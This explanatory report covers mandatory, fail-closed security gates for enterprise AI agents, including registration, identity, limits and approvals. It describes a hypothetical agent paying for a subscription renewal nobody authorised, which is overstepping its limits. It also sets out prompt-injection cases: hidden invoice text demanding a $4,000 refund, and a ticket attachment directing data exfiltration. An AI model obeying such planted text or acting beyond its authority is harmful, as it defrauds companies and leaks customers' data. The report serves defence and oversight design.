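# Mandatory security gates for AI agents and how baseline controls are automated across thousands of them

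## AI agents and why their security cannot be reviewed by hand

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to decide its next steps and acts through tools or connected systems. A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, other software gives the model a goal, updates it on the task's progress, and carries out the steps it proposes, such as opening a file, querying a database or sending a payment. Companies use agents for research, coding, customer service and questions about pay and leave, and many of the people who build them are not programmers.

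Some large companies now run more agents than a security team could examine one at a time. They rely instead on a small set of controls that software applies to every agent of a given class and that the agents' builders cannot switch off. The controls take this form mostly because of how agents work, and only partly because of how many there are.

### How an agent differs from ordinary software and from an employee

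Developers decide what ordinary software will do before they release it, but they decide only part of an agent's behavior in advance. *Six security outcomes for safely building, deploying and operating AI agents* is a baseline drafted by Familusi, Manning and colleagues at the software companies Docker, Snyk and Keycard. It describes an agent as a system that is programmed, while it runs, by the content it processes. That content includes the user's request, documents the agent retrieves, results from its tools, and notes it kept from earlier work.

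OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares three ways of handling the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order, looks for anything odd, and decides whether to pay or ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed validation rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing. The three also respond differently when a document-signing subscription needed to send invoices is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and escalates, while the conventional program halts because no rule covers the case. The agent may infer that renewal helps with the task and try to pay. Even if the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, nobody has authorised a new contract. The same ability to adapt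 that helps the agent process incomplete invoices can lead it to act beyond its authority.

The harness is the software layer around the model. It gives the model instructions and context, connects it to tools and coordinates the work. A tool call is a request in the model's output for an outside function. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which a server offers agents actions and data. Isolating the agent from the machine it runs on depends on the environment and the controls around it, not on the harness alone.

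A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer sends a message with an invoice attached, and the harness passes the text of both to the model. The model responds with a tool call to look up the matching payment. The harness runs the call and returns the result, and the model responds with a second tool call to refund a certain amount on a certain order. The payment service moves the money, and the agent writes a reply. Each tool call is a line of text containing a function name and some values, and another program acts on it, so a check can run before the call takes effect.

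### Prompt injection

The refund agent reads documents written by strangers. A stranger could add a sentence to an invoice, in white letters on a white background, stating that the customer is owed $4,000 and that the agent should pay at once without looking up the order. This is called prompt injection, which means placing text in content an agent reads to make the agent follow someone else's instructions.

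Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the contents of a form as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why no such fix exists for language models. It gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve the application. A database processes commands and data separately, but a language model predicts what comes next from a single stream of text that contains both, so it has no equivalent of a parameterised query. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem, and advises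 designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to whatever tools the model can call. For the retailer, that means treating anyone who can send an invoice as someone who might be able to issue a refund.

A rule in the agent's instructions never to obey commands found in an invoice makes the agent less likely to follow a hidden command, but can't rule it out, because the rule and the invoice enter the same stream of text. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in its models being seen as obedient, calls instructions alone "a weak defense".

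The security firm Gray Swan ran a large public competition with several AI companies and with British and American government institutes to test AI agents against indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Participants had an advantage because they could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how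 often such attacks succeed in real use.

Those models date from 2025, and later ones are harder to fool in some ways. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content that agents process, which is the kind the refund agent faces. PromptArmor's benchmark *FrontierBreach* contains successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including a Gemini 4 model, though PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in the result.

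However, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an assistant with written rules against injection that withstood some 6,000 attempts. He accepts that training against these attacks appears to work, but still would not deploy a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed where those attempts failed. His caution seems right. Suppose one attempt in 200 succeeds, the lowest rate in the competition, and for simplicity that attempts are independent. An attacker could then send the retailer 200 doctored invoices at almost no cost and have a 63% chance of at least one success.

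### Advisory checks and mandatory gates

If nobody can make the model refuse reliably, the protection has to come from something else. A mandatory gate is a check enforced outside the agent that must pass before the agent runs or acts. Neither the agent nor its builder can waive it. An advisory check is a warning, an instruction or a model's judgement that can influence an action but does not block it.

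The sentence "do not refund more than $200" in the refund agent's instructions is advisory. A rule in the payment service that rejects every agent's refund request above $200 is a gate. The hidden text in the invoice may still cause the model to request a $4,000 refund, but the request will fail.

A second model that reads each refund request and flags suspicious ones is only advisory if the refund goes out regardless. If the payment service waits for the second model's approval, the check can block a refund, but a cleverly written invoice might still lead the model to approve one it should reject. OpenAI says review models can help surface ambiguous cases and recommend escalation, but advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

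Four properties make a gate mandatory. Familusi and colleagues call for all four in the sandbox, the closed environment where an agent runs its code, but the properties also apply to other gates.

- It sits outside the model, in a program that the text the agent reads cannot reprogram.
- It applies to a whole class of agents. A central team sets the limits for a type of work, say everything that moves customers' money, and an agent runs under the limits for its class or not at all.
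- Neither the agent nor its builder can edit it. A builder with a deadline has much the same motive to loosen a limit as an attacker does, and usually better access.
- It fails closed, which means that it denies the action when the information needed to judge it is missing. If the payment records are offline and the service cannot confirm what the customer paid, no refund goes out.

A gate that fails closed blocks honest customers when the records are offline. Users also tend to bypass controls that get in the way of legitimate work, often by switching to tools with less oversight, so a badly chosen gate can leave a company worse off than having no gate.

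A gate also blocks only what its rule covers. A limit of $200 per refund does not stop a hundred refunds of $199. Security teams use the term "blast radius" for the harm an agent could still do with all enforced controls in place. If the payment service also caps the refund agent at 50 refunds a day, the most it can wrongly pay out in a day is $10,000, whatever anyone writes in an invoice. The retailer can decide whether it can accept that loss, but the figure covers only money. If the agent can read every customer's records and send email, an attacker might make it send those records out, and no limit on refunds would prevent that or get the records back.

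### Approving an agent, a tool or an action

People often say that a company has "approved" an agent when it has made only one of three quite different decisions.

Approving the refund agent means deciding, before release, whether an agent with a named owner and a stated purpose may run at all. Approving a tool means deciding what the agent may connect to. The retailer's payment service probably offers more than refunds. It may also let a caller change a customer's bank details or export a list of transactions, and permission to use the service should not include permission to do all of that. Tool approvals also go out of date, since an update may give write access to a connector that could only read data last month. Approving an action means deciding whether this agent may refund $180 on this order now. That decision depends on facts that did not exist when anyone approved the agent or the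 tool, such as whether the customer has already had a refund.

In the subscription example, the company had approved the agent and the payment tool and treated those approvals as enough, even though nobody had authorised the renewal itself. Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read confidential records and send email could leak the records.

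Some products rely entirely on a person confirming each action. Familusi and colleagues write that developers running coding agents on their laptops get annoyed by the prompts and click "always allow" or switch off the sandbox. The agent can then reach whatever the developer can. Even an attentive developer sees only the command, not what the code behind it will access or change when it runs.

### The number of agents

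The best-documented large fleet is Microsoft's own, though the count is less certain than it looks. *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* reported in March 2026 that more than 500,000 agents across the company were visible through Agent 365, Microsoft's product for listing and controlling agents. In April, *How Microsoft Does IT* (Powers, Jangir and Johnson, 2026), a set of slides from the company's internal IT organisation, listed "500k+ Enabled M365 apps & agents" as a single item. Either the March figure included ordinary apps, or apps make up so little of the April total that the two figures are still similar. The slides don't show which. They list another 557,000 Power Apps, small business applications that employees build, on a separate line.

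The count was much lower when Microsoft introduced Agent 365. Howell reports in *Microsoft Introduces Agent 365, And Things Just Got Very Interesting* that the executive Charles Lamanna spoke then of more than 130,000 internal agents, with tens of thousands more every month. Many of the half million agents also seem to do very little. Microsoft said they produced more than 65,000 responses a day, so even if every response came from a different agent, only about 13% of them answered anyone on a typical day.

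Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes per agent to read its instructions, check its tools and data access, and record a decision. A simple agent that only searches documents would probably need less. At 30 minutes each, reviewing 500,000 agents would take 250,000 hours, or about 139 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. Reviewing the older count of 130,000 would take about 36 person-years.

Microsoft, with around 200,000 employees, could hire 139 reviewers to check agents by hand, but their work would never finish. If 20,000 new agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", appear each month, first reviews alone would occupy 67 people permanently. Agents that have already been reviewed also keep changing, since users can often connect a new tool or data source to a running agent without a new release that reviewers could inspect. Reviewers also see only the agents they know about, and VentureBeat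 cites Microsoft research in which 29% of agents in the organisations surveyed ran without approval from IT or security teams.

Agents' actions are far more numerous than the agents that need approval. If the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and a person spends two minutes checking each one, the checks take 33 hours of work a day. That would occupy more than four full-time employees for one agent, and they could issue the refunds themselves instead. Reviewing the logs afterwards is not much easier. Dziemian and colleagues consider the records of agents' tool use too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

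*Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026) describes how Microsoft's administrators use rules, scripts and bulk actions to pick out the agents whose permissions, connections or usage need a person's attention. The company's approval scheme lets the lowest-risk agents through automatically. Other organisations are also adding agents in large numbers, though perhaps not yet managing them this way. Microsoft (2026) reported that by November 2026 they had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, which launched in May.

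## Which controls belong in the mandatory baseline

A baseline control is a security measure that a company requires of every agent in a defined class, regardless of the agent's purpose. Each control takes builders' time and can interfere with legitimate work. Most measures that security guides recommend are sensible, but only a few are worth requiring of every agent.

### A test for making a control mandatory

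A control is worth making mandatory if it meets four conditions.

- It limits harm for every agent in the class. A rule that helps only one agent belongs in that agent's own design.
- A machine can check it. Software must be able to reach a clear yes or no, as fast as agents act, without anyone interpreting the result.
- It has few legitimate exceptions. If people need an exception every week, asking for one becomes a formality.
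- Its failure would be hard to reverse. Where a mistake is easy to undo, the company can let the agent act and correct it afterwards.

These conditions are a synthesis, not a published standard, but official guidance supports parts of them. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises companies to prefer deterministic limits, such as removing an agent's access to a tool, over instructions in a prompt. IMDA also treats reversibility as a measure of risk. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled wrongly, but it can't take back an email sent to an outside party.

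The $200 limit on refunds passes easily. It suits every agent that can issue refunds, the payment service only has to compare two numbers, a person can handle the occasional larger refund, and money paid to a fraudster is seldom recovered. IMDA describes a similar limit on payroll at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin and specifies which employee records the agent may use. Secure hardware then rejects any action outside those bounds. Terminal 3 sells this kind of infrastructure, and IMDA does not report how many actions the hardware has rejected.

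Blocking all network destinations except approved ones is a harder case. Leaked data can't be recalled, and software can easily check an address against a list, but the exceptions are hard to manage. Familusi and colleagues point out that an ordinary service has fixed destinations, while an agent picks its own as it plans. They also note that the channels an agent needs for work, such as package downloads, are the ones a thief would use. A short list is enough for the refund agent, but a coding agent would constantly need destinations outside any fixed list. The control can still be mandatory if the company defines its classes narrowly and lets temporary extra access be requested quickly.

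Checking whether an agent's output is correct does not belong in the mandatory baseline. Suppose a refund agent misreads an invoice and refunds $150 to a customer who is owed nothing. The agent had permission, the amount was within its refund limit, and no attacker was involved. To catch the error, a checker would have to read the invoice correctly, which is the task the agent failed at.

Some companies block outputs that fail quality checks. IMDA describes an agent from the Singapore company Cyber Sierra that fills in security questionnaires. A second model criticises each answer, software scores how well the source documents support it, and the system ends the run if the answer has not passed both checks within three attempts. That may be a good control for questionnaires, but its scores and thresholds would be useless for refunds, and the second model can also make mistakes.

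A trial by Google and Singaporean government agencies shows the difference between the two kinds of problem. The agents in the trial operated a web browser as a person would. One agent, while examining a chatbot, sometimes opened a web address because the chatbot told it to. A list of permitted sites can prevent that. Another agent helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need, sometimes because it considered them relevant. No list can specify in advance which details are relevant to each application. IMDA suggests more specific instructions, but these are advisory.

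A ban on dangerous combinations of abilities is a borderline candidate for the baseline. Security engineers use the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to sensitive data and can communicate with the outside. An attacker can use such an agent to steal data, and removing any one of the three abilities prevents this. However, a complete ban would prohibit most customer service agents, including the refund agent, which reads strangers' invoices, looks up payments and writes to customers. The company can instead require that any agent with all three abilities has a fixed limit on at least one. For example, the retailer could restrict each lookup to the records of the customer who wrote in, so that no reply could reveal anyone else's.

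Gates can cover some judgements indirectly, by checking that a step took place. Software can block the release of an agent that has no security test results on file for that exact version, but it cannot assess whether the tests were any good. It can also check that someone approved a particular payment, though not that they read the request. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past. People under pressure may also do the minimum that satisfies the gate.

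### The Agent Baseline

The most detailed published list is the Agent Baseline, the draft by Familusi and colleagues at Docker, Snyk and Keycard. According to Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* (2026), the companies released version 1.0 on July 30, 2026, and asked for comments until September 30, including evidence that a control doesn't work or costs too much to operate. It contains 35 controls, which the drafters group under six outcomes:

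- **Discover** (7 controls): know which agents exist, who owns them, what components they use and what they can access.
- **Constrain** (4): limit which agents and components may run and what they can reach.
- **Authorize** (9): tie each significant action to an identity, a task and a period of validity.
- **Observe** (6): record what agents do in a form that investigators can piece together.
- **Validate** (4): test agents, their components and what they produce.
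- **Respond** (5): stop an agent, withdraw its access and contain the damage.

Each control also has a label for the kind of work it does, and these labels are more useful than the outcomes for deciding which controls to make mandatory.

| Label | Number of controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 6 | A registry of agents |
| Decision | 4 | Approval of a specific action by someone or something independent of the agent |
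| Enforcement | 8 | Refusal to deploy an unregistered agent |
| Evidence | 5 | Logs that link a request to its result |
| Detection | 3 | An alert when an agent's use of data changes unexpectedly |
| Assurance | 4 | Tests with hostile inputs |
| Response | 5 | Withdrawal of an agent's credentials |

About 11 of the 35 controls, just under a third, block anything. These are the eight enforcement controls and three of the response controls. One of the three blocks a compromised component wherever it appears, another denies unverified high-impact actions, and the third blocks unapproved changes to a component, known as a "rug pull". The count is approximate because the labels are imprecise. Independent approval is labelled "decision", although the action cannot go ahead without it, and the control on toxic combinations is labelled "enforcement", although much of its description is about finding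 them.

The other 24 controls are still useful because they supply information that gates need. For example, one enforcement control blocks an agent's deployment unless the company has registered the agent, classified its risk, approved it and kept test evidence for the exact release. But a company could adopt all 24 and still have nothing that stops a wrong payment.

In a hypothetical case from Docker, a customer support agent opens a ticket whose attachment contains a hidden instruction to query the customer database and send the results to an outside address. The network policy blocks the address, and the agent's short-lived credential gives access only to the records permitted for its task. The registry shows who owns the agent, the logs link the odd query to the blocked request, and the response team ends the run while staff handle essential tickets by hand. The other controls help,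 but only the network policy and the credential limit the theft as it happens.

### Where to start

Thirty-five controls are a lot to act on. *The Agent Baseline* (Huszcza, 2026) describes a panel about the draft at Black Hat, a security conference. Someone who had read the draft told the panel that it was right but that she still didn't know what to do "come Monday". Huszcza, who works at Snyk, accepts the criticism. A company can use the draft to check whether it has covered everything, but the draft doesn't set out which controls to do first, and as a to-do list it looks like a two-year programme.

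He would order the controls according to what the agents do. For coding agents on developers' machines, he would start with isolation and with capability profiles, which are centrally defined limits on the files, network destinations, credentials and time an agent may use. A registry of coding agents achieves little if the laptops they run on don't enforce any controls. The limits have to match what the agents actually use, because an agent with overly broad limits starts to make plans that rely on access its task doesn't need, and developers dismiss limits that are too narrow.

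Isolation does little to protect an agent that many employees share, such as a personnel assistant. The risk there is the "confused deputy" problem, which the computer scientist Norm Hardy described in 1988, where a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong person. If the assistant reaches every system through one account, one employee's request can use access meant for another, even without a break-in. Huszcza would therefore start with separate identities and authority tied to a particular request.

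For agents that deal with customers and transactions, he would start with the ability to stop the agent and checks on its results. He asks what would happen to the work if the company had to stop the agent immediately, and suspects almost nobody has a manual fallback ready. Ending the program isn't enough to stop an agent, because a credential it obtained earlier may still work elsewhere.

This last recommendation seems incomplete for agents whose actions are hard to reverse. If an attacker got the refund agent to pay out $200 on each of its 1,000 daily requests, a team that took six hours to notice and stop it would lose about $50,000. The cap of 50 refunds a day would hold the loss to $10,000 even if nobody noticed until the next morning. Huszcza partly covers this, since he wants companies to check irreversible actions before they become final, but a fixed limit takes less work than checking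 each result and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. He based his order on what Snyk sees among companies and on conversations at the conference, and he acknowledges that the draft has no model of how early adoption should differ from late adoption.

### Other published lists

OpenAI gives security chiefs a checklist of seven first actions for deciding which agents are ready for production or wider use. A company should keep an inventory of its agents, rank them by the harm they could do, and write down how an agent might fail or be abused before extending its reach. It should limit access to what the task needs, test the safeguards with malicious instructions, review agents again when they change, and make sure security staff can see what happened and intervene. The checklist also calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Several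 of these are tasks for people, and software could only confirm that someone has done them.

Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* lists a shorter minimum for agents inside the company, with five elements: information protection, an inventory, activity logs, lifecycle management, and isolation that keeps agents from crossing data boundaries. Information protection mainly means labels that mark how confidential a document is and restrict who can share it. Microsoft took the elements from its existing rules for documents and workspaces, which explains why most of them concern data. Agents with more power also go through separate reviews before wide release. Microsoft expects professionally developed agents to meet its policies within 14 days of registration, so part of the scheme relies on a deadline instead of a gate.

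The broadest official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, wrote with the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). It recommends around a hundred practices. Some would make good gates, such as denying access to any agent missing from a trusted registry, allowing only approved versions of approved tools, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Others, such as describing tools without persuasive language, are useful, but no gate could enforce them in full. The agencies don't mark which practices are essential, so a company that wants a minimum has to choose for itself. They are more cautious than the vendors, and tell organisations to deploy agents incrementally and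 limit them to low-risk tasks (ASD's ACSC, 2026).

The United States has no finished federal baseline for agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing control overlays, which NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes as fully specified sets of controls adapted from the agency's general catalogue. As of October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposals. ("Super Intelligence" is the term a September executive order tells federal agencies to use for AI.) The only outline NIST had released was for predictive AI.

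Companies that already follow NIST's general catalogue can use *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* as a stopgap. This pattern by Aurelius and Vitruvius, from the Open Security Architecture project, matches seven areas of agent security to 33 existing NIST controls. It is unusually specific about resource limits, and recommends caps on an agent's calls, running time and costs, with an automatic pause when the agent exceeds them. Its numbering of OWASP's risks doesn't match the published version, so readers should check its references to other lists.

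The top ten for agents from OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, lists risks, so a company can use it to check a baseline but not as the baseline itself. One entry matters for any control that relies on human approval. Auth0 summarises it as using an agent's humanlike, persuasive manner to manipulate people into unsafe actions. An attacker who controls what the agent writes may also control the explanation that the approver reads. OWASP also proposes "least agency", which Aikido explains as granting only the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. Least agency limits how much an agent can do without asking, whereas the older principle of least privilege limits what it can reach.

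### Where the lists agree and differ

The table leaves out NIST because its overlays are unfinished, and OWASP because its top ten lists risks rather than controls. "Not listed" means only that Microsoft's minimum doesn't include a measure. The company may well apply it elsewhere.

| Measure | Familusi and colleagues | OpenAI | Microsoft | ASD's ACSC | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
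| Separate identity for each agent | Yes | In its guide, not its checklist | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Access limited to the task | Yes | Yes | Partly, through data labels | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation | Yes | In its guide, not its checklist | Yes, between data areas | Yes | Yes, mainly for high-risk tasks |
| Approval of high-impact actions | By a person or a fixed rule | By an independent check | Not listed | By a person | By a person |
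| Activity logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security testing | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Means of stopping an agent | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Review after changes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Partly, through regular checks | Yes |

All five want an inventory, logs and some limit on access. They differ most on who should approve an action. IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that may need a person's approval, but it also describes arrangements in which only payments above a set amount need it. If a person had to approve every refund, the retailer would again need more than four people to watch one agent. Familusi and colleagues also accept a "deterministic decision point", a fixed rule that the agent cannot influence. Such a rule is better for small refunds, with people deciding the larger ones.

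The lists also disagree about using AI to check AI. ASD's ACSC recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and approval by several agents for actions of moderate importance. OpenAI's warning against relying on advisory checks alone applies here too. Several models that read the same doctored invoice could all approve it, so their agreement can supplement a fixed limit but shouldn't replace one.

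The national agencies and the Agent Baseline differ less on registration than they appear to, because both keep unregistered agents away from anything valuable. The agencies would deny access to any agent that is not in the registry. The Agent Baseline lets a company tolerate unregistered agents below a risk threshold it sets, but those agents receive no credentials or approved connections from the company.

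Most of the private authors have something to sell. Docker ends its account of the baseline with its own sandboxes, gateway and central control product for agents. Snyk sells security testing and agent monitoring, and Keycard sells software for agent identity, which falls under the outcome with the most controls. Huszcza is open about this, and notes that every vendor, Snyk included, claims to solve agent security. He describes one product that inspects network traffic and another that issues credentials. A company with both could reasonably think it had dealt with agent governance, although neither tests how the agent behaves under attack. Microsoft lists its own labelling product, Purview, as the first element of its minimum bar. OpenAI sells agents and the models behind them, so it gains when companies feel safe enough to deploy more.

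The national agencies and IMDA sell no such products, yet they recommend largely the same measures as the vendors. This is the best reason to think the vendors' lists are more than sales material. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the lists had been written independently, but several of them cite OWASP and NIST. It also rests on expert judgement rather than on measurements of whether companies that follow the lists have fewer incidents.

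### A core set

Seven controls pass the test reasonably well and have support in several of the lists. This selection draws on those lists together, and none of the organisations has published it in this form.

1. **Registration.** An agent without a current registry entry and a named owner gets no access to company systems. A new tool or permission stays off until someone approves it.
2. **Its own identity.** The agent acts under its own account, with short-lived credentials that never enter the text the model reads. Potrec, in *Agent Baseline*, argues that a company has to treat the agent as a separate actor because it makes decisions that neither its users nor its creators specified.
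3. **Default denial.** The agent can use only the tools, data and network destinations that its class allows.
4. **Hard limits on quantity.** Software caps the money, the number of actions and the running time available to the agent.
5. **Independent approval.** An action above a set level of impact waits for a person or a fixed rule that the agent cannot influence.
6. **A log the agent cannot change.** If the log is unavailable, significant actions wait.
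7. **A tested stop.** The company can halt the agent and cancel its credentials, and has tried this before release.

Registration and logging prevent little harm directly, but both belong in the baseline. The other controls depend on each agent's identity and class, which registration records, and nobody can recreate a missing log after an incident. The published lists give limits on quantity less attention than they deserve. These limits are simple to check, and they still work when an attacker has manipulated the model and nobody has noticed.

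With the core controls in place, hidden text in an invoice can no longer make the agent send the customer list to an unknown address, though it can still make the agent issue wrongful refunds up to the daily cap.

The baseline omits security testing and data labels, which several lists include. Security testing is valuable, but an automated check can confirm only that a test took place. The company can instead require test results on file for its riskier classes of agents, where someone has time to read them. Data labels work only if a company has already labelled its documents well, and many have not. Those that have, such as Microsoft, can add a rule that no agent may send a document marked confidential outside the company.

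## Registering and identifying an agent before it may run

An admission gate enforces the first two core controls by requiring every agent to be registered and have a separate identity before it can run. The gate blocks any agent whose record is incomplete.

### From discovery to a decision

Familusi and colleagues spread the parts of such a gate over several controls in the Agent Baseline. In working order, they form six steps.

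| Step | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the agent | Scans of code, cloud accounts, laptops, sign-ins and network traffic | A list of agents, including ones nobody reported |
| Record owner and purpose | Information from the team that wants the agent | A registry entry with an identifier, named owners and a risk class |
| List components | The agent's configuration | The model, instructions, tools and data sources, with their origins and versions |
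| Issue an identity | The registry entry | An account that belongs to this agent alone |
| Test the exact release | The agent as it will run, plus hostile inputs | Results that apply to that version |
| Allow or block | Everything above, plus the limits for the agent's class | A decision that software enforces |

Agents are harder to discover than ordinary software because they may not look like programs. An agent can be a setting inside a product the company has already approved, or even a text file. The same file may be documentation in one folder and a skill in another, so a scanner has to know where each agent product keeps its files. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The scanner also has to watch agents as they run, to catch tools that users connect later. In June, Daily.Entra.News (2026), a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's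 documentation, reported on a preview feature that finds agents through their internet connections.

Familusi and colleagues want the business to register its own agents, while security decides which agents need an entry and what it must contain. This makes sense for the retailer, where the support department knows why the refund agent exists and security doesn't. Each entry has a business owner and a technical owner. Microsoft makes a similar distinction between a sponsor, who decides whether the company still needs the agent, and an owner, who runs it and responds to incidents. The entry should also state whether the work needs a fallback, so that responders know which agents they can switch off without arranging one.

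The component list for the refund agent would include its model, instructions, payment tool, customer database and email connector. It should also show what the agent's accounts permit in practice. If its payment service account can change customers' bank details, the list should include that permission even though nobody intends the agent to use it.

The tests have to match the exact release because one new sentence in the instructions can change how the agent behaves. Agents don't respond the same way every time, so the Agent Baseline calls for the company to set an acceptable failure rate in advance. A test that finds no failures is weak evidence if it is too small to catch rare ones. If one doctored invoice in 200 fools the refund agent, as in the earlier example, a test with 100 such invoices would have a 61% chance of finding no failures. The retailer would need about 600 to have a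 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The final decision should allow an agent to run only if its environment can enforce the limits that the company approved. A refund agent that passed its tests on an isolated server should not start on a laptop without those limits.

### What the logs lose when agents share an account

Suppose the retailer's support staff can ask the refund agent to look into a case. The agent shares one account at the payment service with a chatbot and a nightly reporting script. Dana, an employee, asks the agent about an order, and a week later someone notices a wrong refund of $180. The payment log lists the shared account's name, the amount and the time.

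| Question for the investigator | With the shared account | With a separate identity and a record of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Which program acted? | One of three | The refund agent |
| Who started the task? | Unknown | Dana |
| What could it have done? | Anything the shared account permits | Only what both Dana and the agent may do |
| How can the company stop it? | By disabling all three programs | By disabling the refund agent |

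Besides harming record-keeping, a shared account makes the confused deputy problem more likely. In an example from Familusi and colleagues, text in one developer's repository can lead a coding agent to use access intended for another developer.

Many agents use the account of whoever started them instead of their own. If Dana starts an agent that issues a refund, the log shows that Dana issued it herself. The agent can also do everything Dana can do. If she can close customer accounts, so can an agent that only needs to look up an order.

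A better arrangement identifies both the person and the agent. To use a protected system, a program usually presents an access token, a signed record from an identity provider showing who is asking and what they may do. *Securing the agentic enterprise* (2026), from the independent identity provider Okta, shows how one token can identify both a person and a chain of agents. Its example is Streamward, a composite of companies Okta works with.

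A Streamward employee asks a chat assistant a question that requires searching the company's knowledge base. The request passes through a coordinating agent and then a knowledge agent before it reaches the database.

1. The employee signs in, and Okta issues a token that names only the employee.
2. The coordinating agent exchanges it for a token that permits one thing, which is to call the knowledge agent. The new token names the employee as the subject and the coordinating agent as the actor.
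3. The knowledge agent calls the database through a gateway, which makes another exchange. The final token permits only reading, and names the employee, both agents and the chat application.

At each exchange, Okta checks its policies again and permits only what both the user and the calling agent may do. If Dana may handle only domestic orders and the refund agent may refund only up to $200, together they can refund domestic orders up to $200. An agent further down the chain can receive less authority than its caller, but never more.

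Some work, such as a nightly check of unpaid refunds, starts without a person. For this work, Familusi and colleagues propose that the record list an approved purpose and an accountable owner. It shouldn't attribute the work to an employee who didn't start it.

Okta notes that Uber has built a similar system in-house, with a token exchange at each step. Okta, which sells the alternative, argues that most companies lack the engineers to do the same. The Streamward example illustrates a design but doesn't measure how well it works. The design also depends on the systems at the end of the chain. A database that reads the permission in the token but logs only a generic account name would still lose the history.

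Another limit, which matters more for prompt injection, is that a full chain of names identifies who started a task but not whose text influenced it. If Dana asks the refund agent to process an invoice that contains a hidden instruction, the log will correctly show Dana and the agent, but not the stranger who wrote the invoice. To find the source, an investigator also needs a record of which documents the agent read during the task.

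### Registration and identity in Microsoft's products

Microsoft divides the gate between two products. Agent 365 holds the registry, and Entra Agent ID, part of the Entra identity service, gives agents their accounts. Entra had its own agent registry, which Microsoft is merging into Agent 365. Administrators can use the registry to publish, block or delete an agent, or to assign it a new owner. Microsoft says that blocking an agent restricts access to it across the whole organisation.

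A company can also connect a platform such as Salesforce or Databricks once, and Agent 365 then copies that platform's agents into the registry without any change to their code. According to Microsoft, each entry shows where the agent was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. Many of these agents are already running when they appear in the registry, so copying them in helps the company discover them but doesn't by itself stop any from running.

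Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* announced a preview in May 2026 that lists agents from Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock in Agent 365. Controls to start, stop and delete those agents are to follow. In November, Microsoft added Google's Vertex AI to the platforms whose agents receive an Entra identity. Okta imports agents from Salesforce, Amazon, Microsoft and ServiceNow into its own directory. A large company could easily end up with several overlapping registries that don't match, so it has to decide which one the gate relies on.

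#### Identities and blueprints

Entra creates each agent identity from a blueprint, a template that sets permissions and policies for a group of agents. In *Surfing the AI Wave*, Simons (2025), who led Microsoft's identity business at the time, explained that a company can approve a blueprint once and every agent created from it inherits the settings. Disabling the blueprint shuts down all of its agents. Approving agents this way saves a great deal of reviewing, but an overly broad permission in the blueprint also reaches every agent.

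An agent can have an Entra identity without anyone having approved it. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that every new agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, automatically receives one, and that companies cannot opt out. Microsoft began moving older Copilot Studio agents to the new identities in September 2026. According to Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, companies can also choose a setting that lets any user create a blueprint. The identity makes an agent recognisable, but a separate rule must determine whether it gets access.

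#### Conditional access

A rule that admits only approved agents belongs in Conditional Access, the part of Entra that checks a company's policies before it issues a token. In Microsoft's instructions, an administrator creates a policy that blocks all agent identities from all resources and lists the approved agents or blueprints as exclusions. The administrator first runs the policy in report-only mode, which shows what it would have blocked, and then switches it on.

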